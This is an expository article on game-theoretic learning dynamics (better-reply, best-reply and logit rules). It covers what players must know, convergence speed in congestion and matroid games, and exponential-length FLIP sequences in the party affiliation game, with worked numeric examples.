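# Better-reply, best-reply and logit dynamics in finite games: when they reach equilibrium, how fast, and what players must know

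## The three rules and what each player must know

Game theory studies situations in which several people, firms or machines each make a choice and the outcome for each depends on everyone's choices. Its best-known prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The definition does not specify how players would reach an equilibrium. Better-reply, best-reply and logit dynamics are three simple models of how they might. In each, players face the same game repeatedly and revise their choices by a fixed rule, without planning ahead or making agreements.

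Whether play reaches an equilibrium depends on the game. In some games every sequence of sensible revisions stops at an equilibrium, in others play can cycle forever, and in others it stops only after an enormous number of steps. What players must know to follow the rule matters just as much. A rule that reaches an equilibrium in ten steps explains little about real behaviour if each step requires information that no player could have.

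### Games, profiles and equilibria

A finite game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every action profile. An action profile lists one action for each player and is a possible state of play. The number of profiles grows quickly with the number of players. Two players with four actions each have 16 profiles, and ten such players have more than a million.

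*Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example. One player chooses a row, U or D, and the other a column, L or R. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

At the profile (U, L) both players receive 0, but the row player would receive 1 by switching to D, and the column player would receive 1 by switching to R. At (D, R) both again receive 0, but either player would receive −1 by switching alone. So (D, R) is a pure Nash equilibrium, an action profile in which each player chooses a single action rather than randomising and no player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium is also strict, because switching alone would lower either player's payoff. An equilibrium is not strict if some player could switch alone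 and receive the same payoff.

Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. In such a game, play never settles under any rule that makes a dissatisfied player move.

### One player revises at a time

In the usual set-up, a random draw picks one player each round, with every player equally likely. That player may choose a new action, while the others repeat their last one. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) also uses this set-up. The revising player considers only the others' current actions, not how they may react later, which economists call myopic behaviour.

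Letting only one player move at a time can determine whether play reaches equilibrium. Suppose two people want to meet and each can go to the café or the station. One is at the café and the other at the station. If both revise at once, each goes to where the other was, and they miss each other again, possibly for ever. If only one revises, they meet after one move.

Whether best replies reach an equilibrium can also depend on whether players move in a fixed rotation or in random order. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) finds that this order can matter across all games taken together, but makes essentially no difference to convergence in some well-behaved classes of games. A claim that a rule "converges" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the order in which players move.

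### Better reply, best reply and the logit rule

A better reply is an action that would give a player a strictly higher payoff than the current one, with the others' actions held fixed. A player who follows the better-reply rule switches to a better reply if there is one and otherwise stays put. If there are several, the rule needs a way to choose among them. In *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020) have the player choose uniformly at random. If the player drawn to move has no better reply, the turn passes to the other player.

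A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest possible payoff when the others' actions are held fixed. Under the best-reply rule, the revising player switches directly to one.

The logit rule makes the choice random. The player picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff, after multiplying the payoff by a number β. Write u(a) for what action a would pay against the others' current actions. Then

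probability of choosing a = exp(β·u(a)) ÷ [sum of exp(β·u(b)) over all the player's actions b].

The precision β sets how noisy the choice is. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, regardless of its payoff. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the actions with the highest payoffs. Maddux and colleagues call this rule log-linear learning and describe β as a measure of the player's rationality. Shamma, in the lecture slides *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection* (2010), interprets the rule as a "noisy best reply" and divides payoffs by a temperature T, which is 1/β.

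Suppose that, given the other players' current actions, a player's four actions have payoffs 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the player is now using the one with payoff 1. The better replies are the actions with payoffs 2 and 4, and the best reply is the one with payoff 4. For the logit rule with β = 1, the exponentials of the four payoffs are 1, 2.718, 7.389 and 54.598, which add up to 65.705. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities in the fourth row below.

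| Payoff of the action | 0 | 1 (current) | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply, chosen at random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit, β = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logit, β = 1 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.112 | 0.831 |
| Logit, β = 2 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.979 |

Logit choice probabilities depend only on differences between payoffs. When β = 1, the action with payoff 4 is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the action with payoff 2, and the ratio would be the same if the payoffs were 104 and 102. An action's waste is the payoff that the reviser gives up by choosing it instead of a best reply. The wastes here are 4, 3, 2 and 0, and an action with waste w is exp(−βw) times as likely as the best one. Actions with large wastes become very rare as β grows, but their probability always stays above zero.

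### How the rules are related

A player who is not already using a best reply and switches to one also switches to a better reply, and no other switch would gain more. A better reply need not be a best reply, as the action paying 2 shows. Both rules stop at the same profiles, the pure Nash equilibria, because if no player has a better reply, then everyone is already playing a best reply. The rules can still follow very different paths, and one may reach an equilibrium in a game where the other does not.

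Players using the logit rule sometimes switch to a worse action, so logit is not a better-reply rule. In the example, the player moves to the action with payoff 0 about one time in 65, and a player already using the best action would leave it about 17% of the time. Play under the logit rule therefore never stops changing, but the fraction of time it spends at each profile, called the profile's long-run share, converges. In the stag hunt, which has two pure equilibria, this share can be larger for one equilibrium than for the other.

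As β grows, the logit rule approaches the best-reply rule, except when actions tie. If two actions both pay 4, a player following the better-reply or best-reply rule has no reason to switch between them, but a logit player chooses each with equal probability, however large β is. Many theorems assume there are no ties. Amiet and colleagues draw payoffs from a continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible.

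### What a player has to know

All three rules compare actions using counterfactual payoffs, the payoffs a player would have received from actions they did not take. The rules differ in how much of this information they use.

The least demanding rule is a version of better reply in which the player draws one other action at random and switches if it has a higher payoff than the current one. The player only needs to know which of the two payoffs is higher. In the example, two of the three candidates have a higher payoff, so the player switches with probability two-thirds at each revision. To be sure that no better reply exists, the player must compare the current action with every other one.

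A best-reply player has to know which action is best, but not by how much. Finding it among m actions takes m − 1 comparisons, three in the example, if the player goes through them in turn and keeps the better one each time. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) defines games by each player's ranking of the profiles, without payoff numbers, and better and best replies are still well defined.

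The logit rule requires the payoff values, not just their ranking. If the best payoff in the example falls from 4 to 2.1, the ranking stays the same, and so do the better replies and the best reply. But the logit probabilities at β = 1 change from 0.015, 0.041, 0.112 and 0.831 to about 0.052, 0.141, 0.383 and 0.424. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that each player must know the payoffs of all available actions, including those not yet played, and must also know the other players' actions.

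Yet economists and computer scientists often offer the logit rule as a model of people who know less. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, say that best reply suits players with complete knowledge of the state of play and of their payoffs, and that the logit rule suits large systems whose members have only limited knowledge. The two views are compatible because the logit rule can describe a player's behaviour without being the procedure the player follows. If a player misjudges each action's payoff by an independent random error, picks whichever action looks best, and the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit formula. Such a player never computes an exponential and needs only a rough sense of which action is best, whereas a machine programmed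 to apply the formula needs the payoff of every action before it can draw one.

The fourth kind of information is only the payoff received. In the example, the player would learn that the current action pays 1 and nothing about the other three actions. Marden and colleagues point out that drivers are in this position, since they feel the congestion on the road they took but don't know how it depends on everyone's choice of road. None of the three rules can run directly on such information. Trying another action next round may not reveal what it would have paid this round, because the other players may have moved in the meantime. In the two-by-two game above, D always pays the row player exactly 1 more than U. But a row player who gets 0 from U while the column player is on L, and then tries D just as the column player moves to R, gets 0 again and sees no gain.

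| What the player learns | In the four-action example | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of one comparison | The third action would pay more than the current one | Better reply, testing one candidate at a time |
| Which action is best | The fourth | Best reply |
| Size of every counterfactual payoff | 0, 1, 2 and 4 | Logit rule as a procedure |
| Only the payoff received | 1 | Payoff-based rules |

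The first three rows are in decreasing order of information, since a player who knows every payoff also knows which action is best, and a player who knows which action is best can find an improvement. The last row does not fit neatly into this order. A received payoff is a number, which is more informative than a sign, but it concerns only one action at one moment.

*An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) distinguishes two ways a player can learn counterfactual payoffs, the payoffs that alternative actions would have yielded. The player can calculate them from their own payoff function and everyone else's observed actions, or someone can report them. Reports require less knowledge, because the player need not know the payoff function. Calculation can require a lot of information. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) notes that in models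 of large populations, the usual form of best reply assumes that each agent has perfect information about what the whole population is currently doing.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on the other players' actions but not on their payoff functions. Better reply, best reply and logit are all uncoupled, so no player needs to know the others' payoff functions.

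### How to measure speed

For better and best replies, the natural measure of speed is the number of moves, meaning actual changes of action, before play stops. An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which one player at a time switches to a better reply, so the number of moves is the path's length. A potential is a single function of the action profile that rises whenever a player makes an improving switch. A finite game with a potential has no endless improvement path, as the example of drivers choosing a road will illustrate.

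For the lone player in the example, a best reply reaches the action with payoff 4 in one move, while better replies chosen at random take one and a half moves on average, because half the time the first move leads to the action with payoff 2. With several players this advantage can disappear, since each move changes which actions the others prefer. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) examines hedonic games, in which players sort themselves into groups and care only about the group they are in. It gives instances where the two rules take equally many moves, others where best replies take fewer, and others where better replies take fewer. The instances where better replies take fewer moves depend on particular favourable sequences, so they do not establish that better replies are quicker on average.

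Waiting time is the number of rounds until play first reaches a given profile or set of profiles, such as the equilibria. It can be much longer than the number of moves because it includes rounds in which the player drawn does not want to move. If one player in a hundred has a better reply and the draw is random, that move takes a hundred rounds on average. Under the logit rule players never stop moving, but waiting time is still meaningful. At β = 1 the player in the example picks the best action with probability 0.831 at each revision, so the first such choice takes about 1.2 revisions on average.

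Mixing time measures the speed of noisy rules. Under the logit rule, play forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. From every starting profile, the probabilities of the profiles approach the same long-run shares. The mixing time is the number of rounds until they are close to those shares, whichever profile play starts from. Auletta and colleagues follow the standard convention, under which "close" means that, for every set of profiles, the probability that play is in the set differs from the set's long-run share by at most 1/4.

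Suppose two players each face the four-action choice above, with payoffs that do not depend on what the other does. Once a player has revised, their action follows the logit probabilities exactly, whatever their starting action. After two rounds there is a one-half chance that one player has not yet had a turn, and from the worst start, with both players on the action paying 0, the gap is still about 0.49. After three rounds that chance is one quarter, so the gap is at most one quarter. The mixing time is three rounds for every value of β.

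Mixing can become slow when one player's best action depends on what the others do. Auletta and colleagues describe games with several pure equilibria of similar potential. At high β, play is likely to stay for a long time in whichever one it has reached, although over the long run it spends about the same share of time in each. Play may then reach some equilibrium quickly but take an extremely long time to mix. Maddux and colleagues instead measure the number of rounds until the expected potential is within a chosen margin ε of its maximum. This can happen before the probabilities of play have settled.

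## Choosing a road: every improving move leads towards equilibrium

Drivers who share a road slow each other down, and each wants to take the quickest one. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal described a family of such games, now called congestion games. Each player picks one or more resources, such as roads, machines or suppliers. The cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it, and a player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources they picked. Rosenthal proved that every such game has a pure Nash equilibrium. His proof also shows that players will reach one if they just keep improving their own position.

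### Three drivers and three roads

Three drivers each choose one of three roads. With k users, road A takes 2k minutes, road B takes k + 2 minutes, and road C always takes 5 minutes. A driver's payoff is minus the delay, so a better reply is a switch that shortens the driver's trip. The game has 27 action profiles, but the delays depend only on the number of drivers on each road. The label 3-0-0 denotes the profile with everyone on A, and 2-1-0 denotes a profile with two drivers on A and one on B.

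Rosenthal's potential, Φ, is a sum over the roads. A road with k users contributes the delay it would have with one user, plus the delay it would have with two, and so on up to k:

Φ = sum over all roads r of [d_r(1) + d_r(2) + … + d_r(n_r)],

where d_r(k) is the delay of road r with k users and n_r is its present number of users. At 3-0-0 the potential is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. The drivers' actual delays are 6 minutes each, or 18 in total, so Φ is not the total delay. It is the sum the drivers would pay if they arrived one after another and each paid only the delay at the moment of arrival.

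Suppose a driver leaves a road with k users for a road with j users. The sum for the old road loses its last term, d(k), which was the driver's delay before the move. The sum for the new road gains the term d(j + 1), which is the driver's delay after it. Nothing else in Φ changes, so the change in Φ equals the change in the driver's own delay, even if the move also affects other drivers' delays. A function with this property is an exact potential. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) gives the same calculation in terms of payoffs. With payoffs, the potential is −Φ, which rises with every improvement, but with delays it is easier to track Φ, which falls.

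| Drivers on A-B-C | Delays on A, B, C | Φ | Total delay | Improving moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-0-0 | 6, –, – | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 18 | A to B, A to C |
| 2-0-1 | 4, –, 5 | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 | 13 | A to B, C to B |
| 1-1-1 | 2, 3, 5 | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 | 10 | C to A, C to B |
| 2-1-0 | 4, 3, – | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 11 | none |
| 1-2-0 | 2, 4, – | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 10 | none |

All three drivers start on A. The first mover's best reply is B, which cuts their delay from 6 minutes to 3. Φ falls by the same 3 minutes, from 12 to 9, and play reaches an equilibrium in one move. If the first mover goes to C instead, their delay falls only from 6 to 5, and Φ falls to 11. The driver on C may then move to B, saving two minutes and lowering Φ to 9. Or one of the drivers still on A may move to B first, saving one minute and lowering Φ to 10. With one driver now on each road, the driver on C saves a minute by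 joining either of the others, which lowers Φ to 9.

The last step of that longer path can make the group worse off. If the driver on C moves to A, that driver saves one minute but the driver already on A loses two, so total delay rises from 10 to 11 while Φ falls from 10 to 9. Every improving move lowers Φ, but a lower Φ does not always mean a lower total delay. *Fast and Compact* (Ieong, McGrew and colleagues, 2005) gives games in which best replies, unless they start at a good equilibrium, end at one with a total delay far above the lowest possible. The ratio of the two delays grows in proportion to the number of players times the number of resources.

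Every path in the example ends at Φ = 9, though not always at the same equilibrium. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that all pure equilibria have the same potential, the lowest possible, when each player uses one resource, all players can choose from the same resources, and delays never fall as users are added. If players have different roads open to them or use two resources at once, better replies still stop at an equilibrium, but it may not have the lowest potential. Finding the lowest potential becomes NP-hard once players may use three resources at once, so no known method is fast on all such games.

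### Why improvement paths must end

The argument works for any finite game with a potential. Every improving switch moves the potential strictly in one direction, so play can never return to a profile it has left. Since there are finitely many profiles, the path must stop, and it can stop only where nobody has a better reply, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. Each move also gives the potential a new value, so a path has fewer moves than the potential has values. In the road game Φ takes only the values 15, 13, 12, 11, 10 and 9, so no improvement path has more than five moves. One path takes all five, starting with everyone on C at Φ = 15 and passing through 0-1-2, 1-0-2, 2-0-1 and 1-1-1 before it stops at Φ = 9.

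Monderer and Shapley say that a game has the finite improvement property if every improvement path is finite. The potential need not change by exactly the mover's gain for this to hold. A finite game only needs a function that rises, by any amount, whenever a player makes an improving switch, and the function may change in any way when the mover gains nothing. Monderer and Shapley called such a function a generalised ordinal potential and proved that a finite game has one exactly when it has the finite improvement property.

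The argument just given proves one direction. For the other, Milchtaich describes a function that works in any game without endless improvement paths. It gives each profile a score equal to the number of other profiles from which some improvement path leads to it. If a player improves by switching from profile x to profile y, then every profile that leads to x also leads to y, and so does x itself, which does not count towards its own score. The score therefore rises by at least one. In the two-by-two game with actions U, D, L and R, the scores are 0 for (U, L), 1 for (D, L), 1 for (U, R) and 3 for (D, R), and play climbs from 0 to 3 by either route. The scores do not reflect the size of the gains, which are 1 at every step.

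Rosenthal's sum assumes that a road with k users delays everybody equally. Milchtaich shows that improving moves can cycle when delays differ between drivers. Suppose that driver 1 takes one minute on road A alone and four if it is shared, and always takes two on B and three on C. Driver 2 takes one minute on B alone and four if it is shared, and always takes two on A and three on C. Start with driver 1 on C and driver 2 on B. Driver 1 moves to B, and driver 2 responds by moving to C. Driver 1 then moves to the empty A, driver 2 follows, driver 1 moves to C, and driver 2 returns to B. Each of the six moves shortens the mover's trip, yet play is back where it began. No generalised ordinal potential can exist here, because it would have to rise with every move and still return to its starting value.

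The cycle requires some better replies that are not best replies. At the first step driver 1 could have gone straight to the empty A, and play would have stopped. Milchtaich proves that best replies can cycle in such games with three players but not with two. Even when they can cycle, from every profile some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium in at most r·n(n + 1)/2 moves for n players and r roads. If chance decides who moves next, play therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability one. A potential gives a stronger guarantee, because play then converges under every order of moves.

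### What a driver has to know

When all drivers on a road face the same delay, a driver only needs to know whether another road would be quicker, not by how much, as with better replies in general. Every switch to a quicker road lowers Φ, and drivers don't need to know about Φ for this to happen.

A driver considering another road needs to know its delay with one more car on it, not the delay its present users report. At 2-1-0 a driver on A takes 4 minutes and may hear that B takes 3. If that driver moves, B has two users and takes 4. The profile is now 1-2-0, and both drivers on B may hear that A takes only 2. If one of them moves, A takes 4 again. Drivers who act on reported delays can repeat these moves forever, with Φ staying at 9. Drivers who know the delay formulas can avoid this by counting the cars on the other road, adding one, and working out the delay for that number. Drivers who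 see only their own delay cannot make this comparison and have to learn by experimenting.

Drivers reach equilibrium whatever order they move in, provided that they move one at a time and everyone who wants to switch eventually gets a turn. If all three drivers revise at once from 3-0-0, they can swing between A and B for ever. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) finds the same contrast in a different game, where best replies converge in any order when players take turns but may not converge when they move together.

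In the least informed version of better reply, each round draws one driver and one other road at random, and the driver switches if that road would be quicker. Starting from 3-0-0, the road game then takes only three rounds on average to reach equilibrium, against one round for best replies. The first round always produces a move, and half the time the driver moves to B, which gives an equilibrium. Otherwise the driver moves to C, and it takes two more rounds on average to leave 2-0-1. With probability one-third the next move reaches equilibrium. With probability two-thirds it leads to 1-1-1, where only the driver on C can improve, and that takes another three rounds on average. The expected total is 1 + ½ × (2 + ⅔ × 3) = 3 rounds.

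### How many moves when each player picks one road

Five moves is a small number, but the proof that paths end doesn't guarantee short paths in large games, where the potential could take an enormous number of values. Computer scientists ask whether the number of moves grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of players and roads. Ieong and colleagues proved that it does in singleton congestion games, where each player picks exactly one resource. With n players and k resources, any sequence of better replies ends within n²·k moves. The bound holds even when delays fall as users are added, as when a supplier lowers its price as orders increase.

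Their proof uses the fact that a driver choosing between two roads only needs to know which delay is smaller. It replaces each delay by its rank in a list of all the delays in the game, one for each road and each possible number of users, with equal delays sharing a rank. This doesn't change which moves are improvements, so the possible sequences of improving moves stay the same. The list has at most nk different delays, so no rank exceeds nk. Rosenthal's potential built from ranks is a sum of n terms, so it is at most n²k, and each improving move lowers it by at least one.

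Suppose the delay on road A with three cars were 6,000 minutes instead of 6. The potential at 3-0-0 would then be 6,006, and if each move lowered it by only one unit, it would take 5,997 moves to reach 9. But 6 was already the longest delay in the game, so the ranks would not change. The rank potential would still start at 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and end at 6, so there would be at most three moves, which is the length of the longest path found above.

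When all drivers can use all roads and extra cars never shorten a delay, best replies reach equilibrium even faster, because no driver moves more than once. Call the lowest delay currently available to a newcomer the entry delay. A driver who makes a best reply gets exactly this delay. The move cannot lower the entry delay, because the road just joined is no faster than before, and a newcomer to the road just left would face the mover's old delay, which was longer. The driver's delay can rise later only when someone else joins the same road, and that person then has the entry delay too. So a driver who has moved once never has more than the current entry delay and has no reason to move again. In the road game, three best replies always suffice. If everyone starts on C, best replies take the potential from 15 to 12, 10 and then 9, while better replies could take five moves.

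Without the assumption that extra users never shorten delays, this shortcut is not available. Ieong and colleagues construct singleton games and starting profiles from which every sequence of best replies takes a number of moves at least proportional to the smaller of nk and n². They also construct better-reply sequences whose length grows at least as fast as n^1.5·k, so their upper bound of n²·k for better replies cannot be improved by much. If each round picks one player at random to revise, the expected number of rounds is at most n times the number of moves. If that player also tests only one random alternative per round, the factor is at most n(k − 1).

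### When players pick several resources

Many choices involve a combination of resources, such as a set of servers or a route made of several streets. Comparing two combinations means comparing sums, and replacing delays with ranks can change which sum is smaller. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, found that the argument still holds if each player's permitted combinations form the bases of a matroid.

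A player must be able to exchange resources one for one. Takazawa (2024), in *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities*, states the condition this way. If you take any two permitted sets and remove from the first an item that is not in the second, some item found only in the second can replace it to form another permitted set. All of a player's permitted sets therefore have the same size, called the rank. Choosing any three of twenty servers satisfies the condition with rank 3, and choosing a single road is the case of rank 1. Choosing cables that connect a group of towns without a loop also satisfies it, because removing one cable splits the towns into two parts, and any other complete plan must contain a cable that rejoins them. Routes across a city generally fail the condition, since replacing one street of the northern route with one street of the southern route usually leaves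 no route.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that in a matroid congestion game with n players and m resources, any sequence of best replies ends after at most n²·m·rank moves, where rank is the largest matroid rank among the players. This holds whether delays rise, fall or do both. Because resources can be exchanged one for one, a best reply that replaces several resources splits into pairs, each with one resource dropped and one picked up. The new resource in a pair never has a higher delay than the old one, since the player would then do better to skip that exchange, and in at least one pair its delay is strictly lower. Each pair compares just two delays, so the same holds for their ranks, and the potential built from these delay ranks, a sum of at most n·rank terms, goes down by at least one with each move. If all resources have the same delay function, the bound drops to n²·rank.

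With ten players who each choose three of twenty servers, the bound is 100 × 20 × 3 = 6,000 moves, or 300 if the servers are identical. The game has about 3.7 × 10³⁰ profiles.

The bound covers best replies but not all better replies. Suppose a player trades items with delays of 100 and 1 for items with delays of 50 and 10. The total falls from 101 to 60, so this is a better reply, though keeping the item with delay 1 would have been better still. If eight other delays in the game lie between 1 and 10, and none between 50 and 100, replacing 100 with 50 lowers the sum of ranks by one, but replacing 1 with 10 raises it by nine. The sum therefore rises by eight, and the counting argument in the proof fails. The argument still works if the player makes one improving exchange at a time, which again requires comparing only two delays.

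Because the bound does not depend on the delays, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025) can use it in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* to find perfect equilibria, which remain sensible when players occasionally make mistakes. They give every player a tiny probability ε of making each unintended choice. If all players have the same matroid of choices, the result is another matroid congestion game with slightly altered delays, so best replies in it also stop within n²·m·rank moves.

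In the road game this breaks the tie between the two kinds of equilibrium. At 1-2-0 a driver on B now expects 4 − ε minutes on B and 4 − 2ε on A, so moves to A. At 2-1-0 the drivers on A expect 4 − 2ε minutes on A and 4 − ε on B, so they stay.

No condition weaker than the matroid condition can guarantee short paths if it applies to each player's set of choices separately. Ackermann and colleagues show that if those sets are not matroids, even after removing choices that could never be worth making, one can combine them into a game with an exponentially long sequence of best replies.

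## Choosing sides: certain convergence that can take exponentially many moves

Ackermann and colleagues built their long best-reply sequences from players who choose among combinations of resources, but convergence can be very slow even when each player has only two actions. In the party affiliation game, every player joins one of two sides. Some pairs of players are linked, and the weight of the link measures how much the two want to be apart. A negative weight means that they would rather be together. A player's payoff is the total weight of their links to players on the other side.

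Suppose Ana and Ben have a link of weight 3, Ana and Cleo one of weight 2, and Ben and Cleo one of weight 1. There are eight profiles, but swapping the two sides changes nobody's payoff, so there are only four distinct cases. The cut is the total weight of the links between the two sides.

| Alone on one side | Payoffs of Ana, Ben, Cleo | Cut | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Everyone |
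| Cleo | 2, 1, 3 | 3 | Ana, Ben |
| Ben | 3, 4, 1 | 4 | Cleo |
| Ana | 5, 3, 2 | 5 | Nobody |

When a player switches sides, only that player's links can start or stop crossing, so the cut changes by exactly the change in the mover's payoff. The cut is therefore an exact potential, and better-reply play must stop. If all three players start on the same side and Ana moves first, play stops after one move. If Cleo moves first, then Ana, then Cleo again, play stops after three.

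Computer scientists study the same process under the name FLIP. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, describe it as a method for finding a large cut in a network by moving single nodes across as long as the cut grows. The end points of FLIP are the pure Nash equilibria of the game, which need not be the largest cuts. Suppose four players form a ring with links of weight 1. Players 1 and 2, who are neighbours, take one side, and 3 and 4 take the other. Nobody gains by switching and the cut is 2, but alternating sides around the ring would give a cut of 4.

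The game is also a congestion game. Each link has two resources, one for each side, and a resource has zero delay with one user and delay equal to the link's weight with two. A player who joins a side uses that side's resource on each of their links. A player with several links must change all these resources at once when switching sides, so the one-for-one exchange used to prove fast convergence in matroid games is not possible here.

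A player needs to know only which side contains the greater weight of their own links. With only two actions, every better reply is also a best reply, so the two rules can differ only in who moves when.

### Eight more players, three times as many moves

If all weights are whole numbers, each move raises the cut by at least 1, so the number of moves cannot exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values. A hundred players whose links all have weight 1 therefore stop within 4,950 moves. Such a bound is called pseudo-polynomial, because it is small only if the numbers in the game are small. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* proves a pseudo-polynomial bound for better replies in a game of sorting network nodes into communities. But a ten-digit weight takes little space to write down and allows billions of small improvements.

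Michel and Scott (2024), in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, construct games that use this room. The smallest interesting one has twelve players. Players 1 to 8 form a chain whose links have weights 56, 40, 40, 24, 24, 8 and 8. Two more players, A and B, share a link of weight 7. Players 2, 4 and 6 have links to A with weights 8, −8 and 8, and players 3, 5 and 7 have links to B with weights 1, −1 and 1. Neighbours in the chain start on opposite sides, as do A and B. A starts on the same side as player 1.

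The other two players start the process. One has a link of weight 64 to player 1 and starts on the same side as player 1. It never moves, because it also has a link of weight 128 to the last player, who is on the opposite side. Player 1 is then the only player who can gain by switching. After each move exactly one player can gain by switching, until play stops after 14 moves. The table gives each mover's payoff before and after the switch.

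| Moves | Chain players who switch | Then A | Then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Player 1 (56 to 64), player 2 (48 to 56) | 7 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| 5–8 | Player 3 (40 to 41), player 4 (24 to 32) | 7 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| 9–12 | Player 5 (23 to 24), player 6 (16 to 24) | 7 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| 13–14 | Player 7 (8 to 9), player 8 (0 to 8) | – | – |

A and B move three times each because they both switch after each switch by player 2, 4 or 6, and the next player in the chain must wait for B. Each switch by player 2, 4 or 6 tips the balance of A's links just enough for A to switch, and B follows because its heaviest link is to A. Player 3's links to players 2 and 4 have equal weight, so they cancel out once player 2 has moved. Its link of weight 1 to B then breaks the tie, and favours switching only once B has moved. Players 5 and 7 wait for B in the same way. Some weights are negative because A and B are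 on reversed sides the second time round.

Michel and Scott build the next game by putting a new chain of eight players, with weights eight times as large, around the old game. The first and last players of the old chain take over the roles of A and B. Each run of the new chain triggers the old sequence three times. The sequence can repeat because every player in it moves an odd number of times, so they all end on the opposite side from where they began and the same links still cross between the sides.

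If the old sequence has L moves, the new one has 3L + 8. The first three games take 14, 50 and 158 moves, and the nth game, which has 8n + 4 players, takes 6·3^n − 4. With 84 players the sequence has 354,290 moves, and with 164 players it has about 21 billion. If a random draw picks one player each round, the 84-player game takes about 30 million rounds.

No other order of moves is shorter, because only one player can improve at each step. Knowing more about payoffs would not help a player who follows either rule. Someone who could see the whole network and direct the players could end the 12-player game at once by having players 1 to 8, A and B switch together.

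Nobody in these games has more than four links. Michel and Scott note that four is the smallest limit at which FLIP can take exponentially many moves, because Poljak proved in 1995 that it always finishes in polynomial time when nobody has more than three.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium by any method

A slow process does not rule out a fast calculation, as the simultaneous switch shows. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the class PLS (polynomial local search) in 1988 to study the harder question of whether any method is fast. A PLS problem asks for a solution that no small change improves. There must be polynomial-time algorithms to produce a starting solution, compute a solution's score, and find an improving change or confirm that there is none. Finding an equilibrium of the party affiliation game is a PLS problem because any assignment of sides can be the starting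 solution, the cut is the score, and checking each player in turn finds an improvement if one exists.

A problem is PLS-complete if every other problem in PLS translates into it in polynomial time, so that an answer to the translated problem yields an answer to the original. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding an equilibrium of the party affiliation game is PLS-complete. Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved in *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010) that this holds even if no player has more than five links. Any method that always found an equilibrium quickly could therefore be used to solve every problem in PLS quickly. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed in 2004 that finding an equilibrium is also PLS-complete when drivers with different origins and destinations choose routes through a network.

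Most researchers take this as strong evidence that no such method exists, but it is not a proof. If P equalled NP, so that every problem whose solutions are easy to check was also easy to solve, all PLS problems would be easy to solve too. In December 2026 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow still called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The exponential path above exists whether or not P equals NP, because Michel and Scott list its moves.

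PLS-completeness alone does not imply long paths either. The translation must also be tight, meaning roughly that it cannot turn long improvement paths into short ones. Schäffer and Yannakakis used a tight translation, so from some starting profiles of the party affiliation game, every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long, whatever order the players move in. *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (2026) uses a tight translation from this game to extend the result to the problem of choosing a heavy set of nodes with no links among them by swapping up to three nodes at a time.

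These results concern the hardest cases and depend on unequal weights. With equal weights, play stops within as many moves as there are links, so an equilibrium is easy to find. Even then, *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (2025) shows that finding a second equilibrium, other than the first with the sides exchanged, is NP-hard.

In the party affiliation game, an equilibrium is easy to find if players can randomise. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each side gives a player an expected payoff of half the total weight of their links, so nobody can gain by deviating and this is a mixed Nash equilibrium. This no longer works when players can also prefer one side for its own sake. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) prove that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete in games where each player has two actions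 and both ends of every link receive the same payoff from it. CLS is the class of problems that lie in both PLS and PPAD, and PPAD captures the difficulty of finding mixed equilibria in general games. The same result holds for network congestion games in which the delay on every road is proportional to its number of users.

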